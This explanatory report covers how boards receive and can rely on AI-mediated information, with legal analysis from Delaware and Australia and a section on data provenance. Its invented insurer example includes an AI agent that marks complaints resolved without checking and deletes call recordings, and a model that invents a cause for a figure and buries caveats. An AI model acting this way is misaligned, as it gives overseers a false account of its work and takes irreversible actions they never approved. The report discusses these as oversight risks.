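# What Corporate Boards Should Oversee in the Information That AI Systems Give Them

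## What information reaches a board through AI systems?

A board of directors governs a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy, the accounts and the largest items of spending, and monitors how management runs the business. Some directors, such as the chief executive, are also managers. The rest, called non-executive directors, do not help run the company day to day, so they depend on others for information about it. They usually form the majority of the board in large listed companies.

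Under their legal duty of oversight, directors must try in good faith to have a system that reports serious risks to them, and must act on what it shows. For a part-time director, that system is largely what other people choose to send. In *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memorandum for the accounting firm PwC, DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz describe this as an agency problem, because boards get nearly all their information from the management team they are there to oversee. Directors can also question the auditors, visit a warehouse or read the newspapers, but their regular source is the board pack, the set of papers they receive before a meeting. It typically holds the chief executive's report, the financial results, a list of the main risks, and a paper for each decision management wants the board to take.

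The average board pack was 220 pages long in 2025, up 27% since 2019, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026). The guidance estimates that a careful reader would need between seven and 20 hours, but directors spend about four, or roughly 65 seconds a page. The four-hour figure is anecdotal, and the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body for company secretaries, produced the guidance with Board Intelligence, a firm that sells software for preparing board papers. Even if the true figures are less extreme, both the people who write board packs and those who read them have an obvious reason to use a tool that shortens the work.

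### Five places where AI can enter

In this report, AI-mediated information means any fact that an AI system gathered, calculated, selected, summarised or wrote before it reached the board. Much of this happens long before anyone opens a board paper.

AI systems first affect the information a board receives when data is collected. They transcribe telephone calls, read invoices, look for defects in photographs of a production line and search the news for mentions of the company. Anything a system misses never enters the records, so nobody who uses them later can notice the gap.

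AI can also calculate a figure. A model may estimate how many loans will go bad, or classify payments as suspicious or ordinary so that someone can report the total. The result is an estimate, but in a table it looks like any other number, and the table may not give its error rate.

DeNicola and colleagues write that management teams already use AI to produce board materials, some of which include AI analyses of company data. The company secretaries Pantelides consulted mentioned executive summaries and the restructuring of long reports to fit a board template. They also suggested having AI fill in sections automatically with performance figures from the company's data. She calls for a human review of every AI output before it reaches the board, but one participant said that their team collects the papers without reviewing them, and that the executives who are supposed to check the content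 generally lack the time. Another asked how anyone would know whether an author had used AI.

A director may use an AI tool to condense the board pack. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes directors who have begun to use AI to synthesise and question board materials. Keith Enright, a lawyer quoted in *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (Ciccarelli, 2026), imagines a director who puts a 700-page pack into ChatGPT and asks for five pages to read on the plane. Some companies supply their own tools. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, to acknowledge a bot that supports boardroom work. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and for analysis before meetings.

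The remaining entry point is an AI agent's record of its own work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as answering customers, paying refunds or changing software, with little or no human approval of each step. It usually leaves a log as it works, and a manager who wants to know what happened reads the log or a summary of it. Managers also report on their own divisions, which is partly why companies employ auditors, but a manager has colleagues who saw some of the work, and an agent may not.

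Some writers expect AI to reduce the board's dependence on management. Jørgensen (2026), who works for Board Intelligence, argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors now have analytical tools that only management used to have, and that others may come to expect more of directors because of this. DeNicola and colleagues make a similar case, using the example of a director who compares management's claims with competitors' public filings. The argument holds for outside data, since management does not write or filter a competitor's filings. It is weaker for facts about the company itself, because the director's tool works on papers that management wrote. It may catch a contradiction between the March and June board packs, but it cannot recover a complaint that nobody recorded.

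### A complaint rate on its way to the boardroom

In an invented example, an insurer's board sees a monthly complaint rate, the share of customer calls that include a complaint. In September, customers make 100,000 calls and complain in 5,000 of them, so the true rate is 5%, though nobody at the company knows it.

The insurer's telephone system records 90,000 of the calls. The other 10,000 go to a contractor that answers the telephone at weekends and does not pass on its recordings. People who call at weekends tend to have more serious problems, and 1,000 of them complain. Coverage is the share of relevant events, systems or records that a report could have captured. Here it is 90% of calls but only 80% of complaints, because the missing calls are more likely to involve a complaint. Neither figure includes complaints made by letter or email.

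Software then turns the recordings into text, and an AI classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) marks each call as a complaint or not. It identifies 2,400 of the 4,000 complaints in the recordings. It misses complaints from callers who are very polite, whose words the software garbled because of their accent, or who grumble while asking about something else. It also marks 300 ordinary calls as complaints, so it counts 2,700 complaints in 90,000 calls, or 3.0%.

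The August figure was 3.6%, so the rate appears to have fallen, but the supplier replaced the classifier on 1 September. Customers may have had less to complain about, or the new model may be less likely to classify a call as a complaint. To find out, someone would have to run both models on the same calls, and ideally listen to a few hundred of them.

A language model drafts the board paper from the dashboard and the previous month's paper. It writes that complaints fell from 3.6% to 3.0%, below the 3.5% target, as improvements to the service took effect. Nothing in the data supports that explanation. Board papers usually give a cause, and the model has supplied one. It has also moved the two notes about the new classifier and the weekend calls to an appendix. The head of customer service finds the draft plausible and approves it.

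A director who has one evening to read the board pack asks an AI tool for a summary and reads that complaints are down and within target. The summary omits both percentages, the appendix, and a table showing that complaints about flood claims had doubled. An omission is material if knowing about it could change a board's decision, so whether these are material depends on the agenda. If the board is to renew the weekend contractor's contract at the same meeting, the missing calls matter a great deal.

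The insurer also has an AI agent that answers complaints. It writes to the customer, closes the case and logs it as resolved, without anyone asking the customer whether the problem was fixed. The paper reports that the company resolved 94% of complaints within two days, but this figure only counts cases the agent closed. The agent then deletes the call recordings of closed cases to save storage, so they are no longer available when a director eventually asks for a recount.

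The delay is another problem. If a billing fault on 2 September caused many of the complaints and the board meets on 20 October, directors hear of it nearly seven weeks later. A monthly cycle makes the reporting lag, the time between an event and when the people responsible for acting on it are told, long even when every figure is right.

All of this could go wrong without AI, since clerks miscount and managers polished papers before language models existed. The automated figure may well be better, because the classifier went through 90,000 calls and a clerk might have listened to only 500. But the classifier's mistakes are systematic, so a larger sample doesn't reduce them. With AI, it is also harder to find someone who remembers deciding what to leave out.

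### How many directors use AI

Several surveys in 2026 asked about directors' use of AI, and companies that sell board software ran or helped run most of them. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports a poll of American directors by Corporate Board Member, a publication for directors, and the research arm of Diligent, which makes software for sharing board papers and running meetings. OnBoard, which also sells board software, published the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026). *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) surveyed Norwegian board members for a research centre at the Norwegian School of Economics, together with Orgbrain, a board-software company. The exception is *Board use of AI* (Deloitte, 2026), a survey by the accounting firm and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and lawyers. Most of its respondents, however,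 were not directors.

| Survey | Date and respondents | Use of AI in board work | Policy on directors' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolen (Diligent) | Published June 2026; 104 directors of US public companies | 82% used generative AI in the past six months | 54% have no guidance; 6% have a formal policy for the board |
| OnBoard | Closed 1 June 2026; 531 directors, executives and governance staff | 92% of directors used AI in the past six months | 63% of boards have no formal policy; 6% enforce one |
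| Lang and colleagues (with Orgbrain) | January–February 2026; 777 usable responses | 73% use it often, occasionally or as an experiment | 57% have no formal guidelines; 14% have clear ones |
| Deloitte | March–April 2026; 92 public and 14 private companies, mainly company secretaries and counsel | 71% at public companies do not know | 51% of public companies have no policy specific to the board |

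The high figures include very light use. In Diligent's August 2025 survey, 66% of directors had used AI for board work, but Ciccarelli's breakdown shows that 31% were "dabbling" and only 10% used it regularly. PwC asked a narrower question and got a lower figure, with 40% of directors using AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. Self-selection also pushes the numbers up. The Norwegian survey invitation could have reached about 70,000 people, and 957 began the questionnaire. Lang and colleagues treat their adoption figures as an upper bound.

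In Diligent's poll, about 30% of directors had used AI to summarise the board pack. In Norway, 40% of directors who use AI do this, or a little under 30% of everyone who answered the question on use. OnBoard's figure is 54% of directors who use AI, or about half of all directors surveyed, but its answer option covered reports and documents of any kind. About a third seems a fair estimate for this group of engaged, mostly experienced directors, but there is no good figure for directors in general.

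In Deloitte's survey, 71% of public-company respondents could not say whether their boards had used AI in meeting-related work. This is arguably the most useful result in the four surveys, because the respondents are the company secretaries who assemble and send out the board pack. Directors also seem to know little about each other's use of AI. In Diligent's poll, 49% had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case in which board materials had gone into a tool outside the approved environment. Both can be true if directors use ChatGPT only for background reading. It is also possible that directors do not discuss with each other what they put into these tools.

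Two later accounts of these results contain small errors. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, a post for the Society for Corporate Governance, writes that 49% of directors said such tools are being used, but Nolen had written that they had heard of such use. MFDF's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards’ Use of AI* (2026), a notice from a forum for mutual fund directors, calls Deloitte's respondents directors, so a reader who saw only the notice would mistake the views of company secretaries for those of the board.

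Where boards have written rules, the rules deal mainly with confidentiality and with which tools directors may use. Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expect directors to review AI outputs, validate the sources or check accuracy. Board members may be more concerned about accuracy than their policies are designed to address. In Norway, 69% named accuracy and reliability as a concern, about as many as named confidentiality. OnBoard presents a written policy as the best predictor of an effective board, since 88% of respondents with an enforced policy said their board had become more effective over the past year, against 55% of those with none. This is weak support for the claim, because the comparison rests on 32 respondents who rated their own boards, and OnBoard concedes that boards with enforced policies tend to be larger and better resourced.

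The surveys also focus on how directors use AI. Pantelides gives one rough indication of management's use, reporting that 5% of governance professionals and directors are confident that AI is being used smartly in their board reporting. None of the four surveys measures how many figures in a board pack came from a classifier, or how many sentences are based on an agent's log. Even a strict policy on directors' use of ChatGPT would not have changed the insurer's complaint rate, because that figure was produced before the pack reached them.

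### Origin, omission and irreversible consequences

Origin is one of three matters a board should oversee in the information it receives through AI systems. Directors need to be able to learn a figure's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who collected them, when, and under what terms. They also need to be able to learn its lineage, which is the record of each step that turned the source data into the reported figure. When a large decision depends on a figure, they may also want assurance, which is a check by someone who did not produce it.

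A figure can have a flawless lineage and still leave out the weekend calls. Lineage describes what happened to the data that went into the figure, so it is of little help in finding what was missing. A director has to ask separately which events the report could not have captured, and what the author left out or was lost in the summary.

An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or not at a cost the company could bear. Even a perfect report of such an action comes too late, whereas a board that learns in October that September's complaint rate was wrong can correct it in November with some embarrassment. The insurer's deleted recordings are a small example of an irreversible action. Such actions have to be controlled beforehand, for instance with an approval gate, a point at which the system must stop until an authorised person agrees. The board therefore has to know what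 its agents can do before it reads reports of their actions.

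## May directors rely on what an AI system tells them?

The insurer's directors did not count the complaints themselves, and company law does not require them to. A board could not function if every member had to check every figure in the board pack, so the law lets directors rely on other people, within limits. Lawmakers wrote those limits with people in mind, so it is uncertain how they apply to figures or text that an AI system produced.

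Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware and Australia. Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and its courts developed the duty of oversight. In March 2026, the Federal Court of Australia decided a case about what a casino company's directors should have learned from their board packs, and the judge added remarks on directors' use of AI.

### Reliance in good faith

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before making a decision. Delaware courts ask whether directors considered the material information that was reasonably available, and usually find a breach only where they were grossly negligent. Delaware companies may adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaching this duty. Such a clause cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty, which is one reason shareholders who sue over poor oversight tend to allege bad faith.

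Directors who relied on someone else have a further defence in subsection (e) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which lawyers call section 141(e). It fully protects a director who relies in good faith on any of the following:

- "the records of the corporation";
- information, opinions, reports or statements that the company's officers, employees or board committees present to the company;
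- the same kinds of material from "any other person", if the director reasonably believes that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if someone selected that person with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

Uebler (2010), in the *Business Lawyer*, traces the protection back more than six decades. A typical use is in valuing a company, a partly subjective task that most directors have to leave to bankers.

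The requirement of good faith limits the defence. A director who knows that the insurer has a new classifier, and that nobody has compared it with the old one, would struggle to claim good-faith reliance on the fall in complaints. A director who did not know this would probably be safe. Section 141(e) alone therefore gives directors little reason to ask how a figure was produced, but the duty of oversight obliges them to try to find out about serious risks.

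### The duty to have a reporting system

The usual name for that duty comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Allen headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases. Caremark, a healthcare company, was investigated for four years over alleged breaches of the law by its employees, and shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. The opinion is the most cited on directors' oversight, but it held no director liable because Allen only had to decide whether to approve a settlement.

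Later courts held that directors breach the duty either by making no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring what it shows, including warning signs known as red flags. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* adds that company officers owe a similar duty, which essentially requires them to report red flags upwards. Courts have become more receptive to Caremark claims in recent years, but they have also described such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, mainly because the plaintiff has to show bad faith.

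The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an alleged failure to have any system at all. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case for law students, also titled *Marchand v. Barnhill*, management received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak. The shareholder who sued said the board's minutes for that year did not mention them.

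The court let the claim proceed. According to the law firm Troutman, the court considered food safety one of the most central issues at a company whose only product was ice cream. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court on the "bottom-line requirement" of Caremark, that the board must try to put in place a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting. The judges were deciding whether the complaint was strong enough to go forward, so they took its allegations as true and sent the case back to the lower court. Claims against the directors of Boeing and of Clovis, a drug company whose board allegedly ignored red flags, later survived the same test.

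Marchand matters for AI-mediated information mostly because Blue Bell's management had reports that allegedly did not reach the board. A company whose agents pay claims may log every payment, but the log does not help its directors unless some procedure brings serious failures to their attention. But a dashboard that reaches the board every month would probably count as a system even if its classifier missed 40% of complaints, as the insurer's did. Directors who try in good faith and end up with a poor system have not breached this duty, though they may breach it later if they learn how poor the system is and carry on regardless.

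Directors may find this hard to learn. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that AI systems often work as black boxes. People cannot easily tell which inputs decided a result, which complicates a company's internal monitoring. A court would presumably make some allowance for this difficulty, but less if the system did something central to the business and the board had never discussed it.

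### Does an AI tool count as a person?

Some lawyers argue that section 141(e) cannot protect a director who relies on an AI tool, because the tool is not a "person". An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' notes, says that AI cannot exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility, and concludes that a board has to rely on the people who use and validate it. A post on JD Supra, a similar site, raises the same question about California, whose statute also protects reliance only on listed kinds of people, such as officers, lawyers and accountants.

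The wording of the Delaware statute supports the view that the tool itself is not a person. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, whereas section 141(e) refers to a "person", which presumably includes firms such as investment banks. Software is neither a human being nor a firm. A director might argue that the relevant person is the company that supplies the software. This argument could work for a specialist firm that sells estimates of flood risk and vouches for them. It is weak for a general chatbot, because the supplier is an expert in building language models and has formed no opinion about the insurer's complaints.

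The claim that directors may rely on AI output only through people who validated it has less support in the statute's text, and goes too far as a reading of it. If the head of customer service signs off a paper that a language model drafted and sends it to the board, an officer or employee has presented a report. Section 141(e) does not require that a person write the first draft or that anyone check it. Directors can probably rely on the paper as they could on one by a junior analyst, unless they know or suspect that nobody read it before it went out. Validation is good practice, though, because an unchecked paper is more likely to be wrong.

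A director who uses ChatGPT to summarize the board pack has less protection. Nobody presented the summary to the company, and ChatGPT is not an officer, an employee or an expert selected with care. The director could claim to have relied on the pack itself. In the insurer's case, that claim would hurt the director, because the pack contained the table on flood claims that the summary left out.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system's output counts as one of the records of the corporation. The part of section 141(e) that covers records does not mention a person, and machines have written company records for decades. A court is unlikely to refuse to treat a shop till's daily total as a record because no clerk typed it, and an AI agent's log of the refunds it paid looks much the same.

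It is more doubtful that a summary or a forecast counts as a record. The heading of section 141 describes the subsection as "reliance upon books", which suggests ledgers and minutes. The statute deals separately with opinions and reports, and attaches conditions to those from outsiders. If a company could turn a summary into a record by saving it, it could do the same with a consultant's opinion, and the conditions about competence and careful selection would have no purpose. The insurer's complaint rate falls in between, because it is a count, but of items that a model selected. No court appears to have decided the point.

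Australian law requires more of directors. In the lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the chief justice of New South Wales, examines section 189 of the Corporations Act. Under that section, a court must presume that a director's reliance on information was reasonable if it came from a competent employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a board committee. The director must also have acted in good faith and made "an independent assessment" of the information. Bell doubts that the section guarantees a safe harbour to a director who relies on an AI tool, because the expert must be a person. If an adviser uses AI, the director may need grounds to believe that the adviser is competent to use it responsibly.

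The independent assessment is the harder condition to meet. Bell asks how a director could make one when nobody knows the underlying data or the reasoning behind the answer. He sees a similar problem with delegation. Directors may delegate their powers to "any other person", which excludes AI, and he leaves open whether they have in effect delegated to AI if a manager simply passes the task to an AI tool. He cites the academics Locke and Bird, who suggest that the rules on reliance may become too restrictive as more information comes without a human author. Bell was giving a lecture, and said he would mostly raise questions that might later come before him as a judge.

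The table gives the likeliest reading of each statute. Courts have yet to test these readings on AI output.

| How the information reaches a director | Delaware, section 141(e) | Australia, section 189 |
|---|---|---|
| A manager presents a paper that AI drafted | Probably protected as an officer's or employee's report | Protected if the director reasonably believes the manager is competent and makes an independent assessment |
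| An outside adviser uses AI to write a report | Probably protected if the subject is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with care | As above, and the adviser may also need to be competent in using AI |
| An AI agent's log shows what it did | Perhaps protected as a company record | No separate protection for records, so a person must give or prepare the information |
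| The director asks an AI tool for a summary | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

### What Star's board did not hear

*ASIC v Bekier* is a detailed example of directors relying on a board pack that left things out, though the case did not involve AI. Australia's companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued 11 directors and executives of Star Entertainment, one of the country's largest casino operators. Seven were non-executive directors. *Section 180 in action*, a guide to the judgment by the law firm Mallesons, divides the case into Star's dealings with junket operators and with its bank.

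A junket operator brings wealthy gamblers to a casino. Star's largest was Suncity, whose annual turnover there grew from about A$2.1 billion to A$5.9 billion between the 2017 and 2019 financial years, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star gave Suncity an exclusive gaming room called Salon 95. Senior managers knew of troubling conduct by Suncity's representatives in the room and of reports that linked Suncity to crime. They also had a report from the accounting firm KPMG on deficiencies in how Star managed money-laundering risk.

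The bank, National Australia Bank, had cash machines at Star's casinos that accepted debit cards from China UnionPay, which prohibited their use for gambling. Star's customers obtained more than A$900 million with these cards between 2013 and 2019. When the bank and China UnionPay wanted confirmation that customers were not using the cards to gamble, Star sent the bank a misleading email on 7 November 2019. Star's executives did not tell the board.

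*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026) describes how this information should have reached the board. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, was the main point of contact between the board and the other executives. Paula Martin was general counsel, company secretary and later also chief risk officer, so she held much of the information about the risks. According to the judgment, Gregory Hawkins, an executive responsible for the Sydney casino, did not tell the directors what he knew about Salon 95 at board meetings on 26 July 2018 and 15 August 2019.

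Other facts reached the board in a form that was easy to miss. Another law firm's account, Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, reports that relevant information was sometimes buried in appendices, as the insurer's note on its new classifier was, or understated in the chief executive's reports. According to *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), the directors also argued that critical papers had arrived only minutes before a meeting.

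### Why the executives were liable and the directors were not

All 11 defendants owed the same duty under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. Unlike a shareholder who brings a Caremark claim in Delaware, ASIC did not have to prove bad faith.

Bekier and Martin had the facts and were responsible for passing them on. The court found that Bekier had not dealt properly with the KPMG report, managed the risks from Salon 95, or reported the card problem to the board. It rejected other claims against him, including one about his approval of more credit for two junket customers. Martin was liable for failing to inform and advise the board about Suncity, for her part in misleading the bank, and for not telling the board that the bank had been misled.

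The non-executive directors were in a different position because of what they did not know. In passages that Bell quotes, Justice Lee explains that directors may rely on management's information without verifying it unless they know, or with ordinary care would have known, of facts that make reliance unreasonable. They must enquire if something has made them suspicious or would have made a prudent director suspicious. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) reports Justice Lee's conclusion that a reasonable non-executive director would have assumed that management was still handling the risks adequately and that it would have raised any material issue.

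ASIC had relied partly on what the directors would have discovered if they had asked more questions. Lee considered this flawed, as the law firm Ashurst explains, because the answer to a question cannot show that a reasonable director would have thought to ask it. The same reasoning would help directors who receive a misleading paper from a language model, because an omission rarely looks suspicious. The insurer's directors, for example, had no obvious reason to ask about weekend calls. Their case would be weaker if they had seen the note about the new classifier, or if newspapers had been reporting many complaints.

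In the penalty judgment, Lee attributes the directors' success to how ASIC had pleaded its case, and writes that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds. With one limited exception, they had all failed to pursue lines of inquiry as rigorously as one might expect at a casino company. A regulator that framed its allegations differently might therefore do better in a future case. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' statement *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026) describes this as the first case against a board over its oversight of non-financial risk. The case did not change the rules, however, and the legal magazine LSJ reports that Lee did not see it as a case of "novelty in legal principle".

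According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), in June 2026 the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. Martin received a penalty of A$400,000 and a seven-year ban, and both must pay 45% of ASIC's costs. Hawkins and another executive, Harry Theodore, had admitted breaches before the trial and received much lighter penalties. Hawkins was ordered to pay A$180,000 and banned for 18 months, and Theodore was ordered to pay A$60,000 and banned for nine months. Bekier and Martin filed appeals on 14 July. ASIC has said it will not appeal the ruling on the non-executive directors.

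### Information overload and the judge's remarks on AI

Star's directors argued that nobody could realistically absorb board packs of this size and give proper weight to information buried in them. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) writes that the argument "must and did fail". Justice Lee relied on *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 case in which Justice Middleton held a property group's directors liable for approving accounts that wrongly showed large short-term debts as long-term. Justice Middleton accepted that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, but held that they must understand what they approve. He also held that they cannot plead that they received too much to read, because a board can control the information it receives.

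Lee thought boards had ignored this advice for 15 years. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* quotes his description of "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs" and mentions packs of 300 to 700 pages.

Being overloaded with long papers did not excuse the directors, but they won because ASIC did not prove that a careful reader of those papers would have realised that something was wrong. As Clayton Utz explains, ASIC could not bridge the gap between what the directors had been told and what they should have discovered for themselves.

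The directors in *Healey* lost because the accounts were their own responsibility and they already knew enough about the group's debts to spot the mistake. Lee makes the same distinction in another passage that Bell quotes, writing that directors cannot let management's advice replace their own examination of an important matter that belongs specifically to the board. A director therefore takes a greater legal risk by reading only an AI summary of the annual accounts than by reading only an AI summary of a routine report on call-centre staffing.

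This problem of volume led Lee to comment on AI. According to Sharry and colleagues, he thought it naive to deny that many directors use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and accepted that "principled and transparent" use could relieve some of the overload. He advised boards to adopt formal policies instead of tolerating undisclosed use.

Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) summarises the qualifications he attached. Directors must receive papers they can digest without an AI summary, so management cannot send 700 pages and assume a chatbot will shorten them. A summary does not replace careful reading, and ethical judgement stays with the directors. He applied the call for transparency to management's use of AI to write the pack as well as directors' use of it to read the pack.

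None of this affected the outcome. Shadow AI Watch (2026), an anonymous website, calls the remarks obiter, meaning that the judge did not need to make them to decide the case. This is right because the conduct at issue took place no later than early 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT launched, so no director of Star could have used it to read the papers. Obiter remarks do not bind later courts but can persuade them, and Bell has already endorsed the advice about formal policies.

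Law firms have responded to the remarks with rather different advice. Sharry and colleagues list many uses for AI before, during and after a meeting, from finding anomalies in financial reports to drafting the minutes. Maddocks sees "no clear pathway" for directors to use AI in carrying out their duties, and warns that anyone who relies solely on an AI summary faces a significant risk of liability. The warning seems sound for a director who never opens the board pack. Even then, a regulator would have to prove that a careful director would have read the pack and acted differently.

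### Whether AI will raise the standard of diligence

Several academics go further and expect the law to require directors to use AI. Directors must inform themselves to a reasonable extent, and what is reasonable depends partly on what information they can get. As AI tools become cheaper and more common, directors can get more information and have less excuse for not looking for it. Bell collects several versions of this argument. O'Malley expects courts to ask whether directors used every generative AI tool that could have added value, and Möslein thinks the duty to be informed may become a duty to obtain AI predictions. Godwin broadly accepts that existing duties may require directors to use AI. Locke and Bird see a dilemma, because directors who refuse to use AI may fail the company, while those who use it may be unable to exercise independent judgement over what it does.

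Bell himself thinks it may be too prescriptive to expect boards to consult all the digital information available, often under time pressure. In his view, a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to make the decision. But he suggests that when a decision depends on large volumes of data, directors may increasingly benefit from using AI to check a belief they have formed themselves.

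Bell is firmer about the opposite mistake, relying blindly on AI. Under Australia's business judgment rule, directors meet their duty of care if they act in good faith, have no personal interest in the decision, inform themselves appropriately and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's interests. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that directors who simply adopt an AI tool's recommendation could use this defence, because earlier cases require a conscious decision and some reasoning of the director's own. Existing judgments already count against blind reliance on AI, whereas support for a duty to use it comes mostly from academic writing.

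The academics' prediction is more plausible for Australia than for Delaware. Australia's section 180(1) refers to a reasonable person, so if most careful directors began to search their board packs with AI, a court could come to expect it. In Delaware, a Caremark claim requires bad faith, and a director who reads the pack and asks sensible questions but doesn't use a chatbot is not acting in bad faith. Even in Australia, the regulator lost its case against seven directors although the judge criticised their lack of curiosity. Jørgensen may be right that people will come to expect more of directors, but it could be years before any director is liable for falling short.

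AI may change directors' legal position sooner by leaving evidence of what they knew. Sharry and colleagues warn that courts and regulators may be able to obtain a director's AI chats, as they can emails. Suppose the director's tool had listed the doubling of flood complaints ninth out of ten points, and the director had done nothing. The chat would show that the warning had been on the director's screen. In Delaware, a shareholder could use it to argue that the director had consciously ignored a red flag. In Australia, the warning could trigger the duty to enquire. Star's non-executive directors benefited because nobody had pointed out the problem to them, and a summary that did so would remove that defence.

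A recent Delaware case shows how damaging such a record can be. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, as Bell recounts it, the chief executive of the video-game publisher Krafton wanted to avoid paying $250 million to the sellers of a studio the company had bought. Krafton's lawyers told him that dismissing the studio's key employees would not settle the matter and could lead to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT and followed almost all its recommendations. He later deleted the chats, but ChatGPT's output still became evidence against him at trial. The court found that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement. The case concerned bad advice, not false information, and nobody claimed that directors had breached their duties.

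No court appears to have held a director liable for relying on information that came through an AI system. Bongiorno and colleagues wrote on 14 May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet ruled on a Caremark claim about overseeing AI risk. In August, Maddocks still described the potential liability of directors who use AI as undeveloped. One reason may be that such cases take years. In the Star case, the last events took place in March 2020, ASIC sued in December 2022, and the court ruled on liability in March 2026. On the same timetable, a court would rule on a board paper from the autumn of 2026 in about 2032.

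## How can a board know where AI-reported data come from?

Company law generally lets directors rely on a figure until something gives them reason to doubt it. A director who has doubts, or who is about to approve a large decision, needs to find out where the figure came from. How easy this is depends on how the AI system got the figure.

### Training data, retrieved documents and company records

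Suppose the insurer uses a language model to draft a board paper on flood insurance, and the draft contains this sentence: "Flood claims rose by 12%, in line with the market, because winters have become wetter." The three parts of that sentence may each have a different origin, though a director sees a single claim.

The 12% probably comes from the company's own data. AI tools often calculate such figures by writing a database query, a short program that selects records and adds them up. If the company saves the query, anyone can see which claims it counted. *PROV-XML* (Hua, Tilmes and colleagues, 2012), a technical format drafted for W3C, the web's main standards body, records provenance as the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. For the 12%, the entities are the claims table and the query, the activity is the calculation on a particular date, and the people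 include whoever entered the claims and whoever approved the query.

The comparison with the market may come from a document the tool retrieved. Many AI tools search the web or the company's files when someone asks a question, and give the model the passages they find. A good record includes the page's address, the date of the search and a copy of the passage, since web pages change. A reader can then compare the passage with the sentence in the board paper.

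The explanation about wetter winters may have no specific source. A language model learns from training data, an enormous collection of text and other material that its developer assembled. Training turns this material into billions of numerical settings, and a sentence the model writes usually can't be traced back to a particular document. Asking the model for its source is unreliable, because it may give a plausible reference that it never used. The developer may have good records of its training datasets, but a customer rarely sees more than a summary.

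| Where the fact came from | What a good record holds | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Company data | Source tables, query, date of the calculation, person who approved it | Whether staff entered the original records correctly |
| Retrieved documents | Address, date, copy of the passage | Whether the passage is true or supports the claim |
| Training data | The developer's description of its datasets | Which document a particular sentence came from |

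Management could mark whether each important claim in an AI-drafted board paper comes from company data, a retrieved document or neither. If it comes from neither, the claim has no known source, and someone should find one or delete the claim.

### The fields of the Data & Trust Alliance's standard

Companies also buy data, and have to depend on the supplier's description of it. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large businesses, set out to make these descriptions consistent. The consortium's *Data and Trust Aliance Release* (2023) lists the eight parts of its November 2023 draft: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage.

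In Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024), Saira Jesani, the Alliance's executive director, says that experts from 19 companies, including IBM, Mastercard and Pfizer, worked on the standards and that more than 50 organisations helped to test them. To make the standards practical for organisations of all sizes, the group reduced the eight parts to three, which cover where a dataset came from, how it was created and whether a company may legally use it.

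The fullest list of fields comes from *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by Lisa Bobbitt, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the committee now developing the standard. The table groups the main fields under the three questions, with invented entries for a file of flood scores that the insurer buys.

| Question | Fields | Entries for the flood scores |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the dataset come from? | Title, unique identifier, issuer, source | A data supplier issued the file, and its source is a set of public flood maps |
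| How did someone create it? | Dates of creation and issue, format, method | The supplier issued it in March 2026, using a model to turn maps from 2019 into a score for each home |
| May the company use it? | Confidentiality and privacy levels, places of processing and storage, licence, intellectual property, usage rules | The insurer may use it to price policies and estimate losses |

Separate fields for issuer and source matter most when data are bought. The CDP Institute, an organisation concerned with customer data, explains that these fields identify the legal entity responsible for creating the data even when another organisation supplies them. Without the source field, the insurer would know only whom it had paid. The dates are just as useful, because a file issued in March 2026 looks recent even if it describes conditions in 2019.

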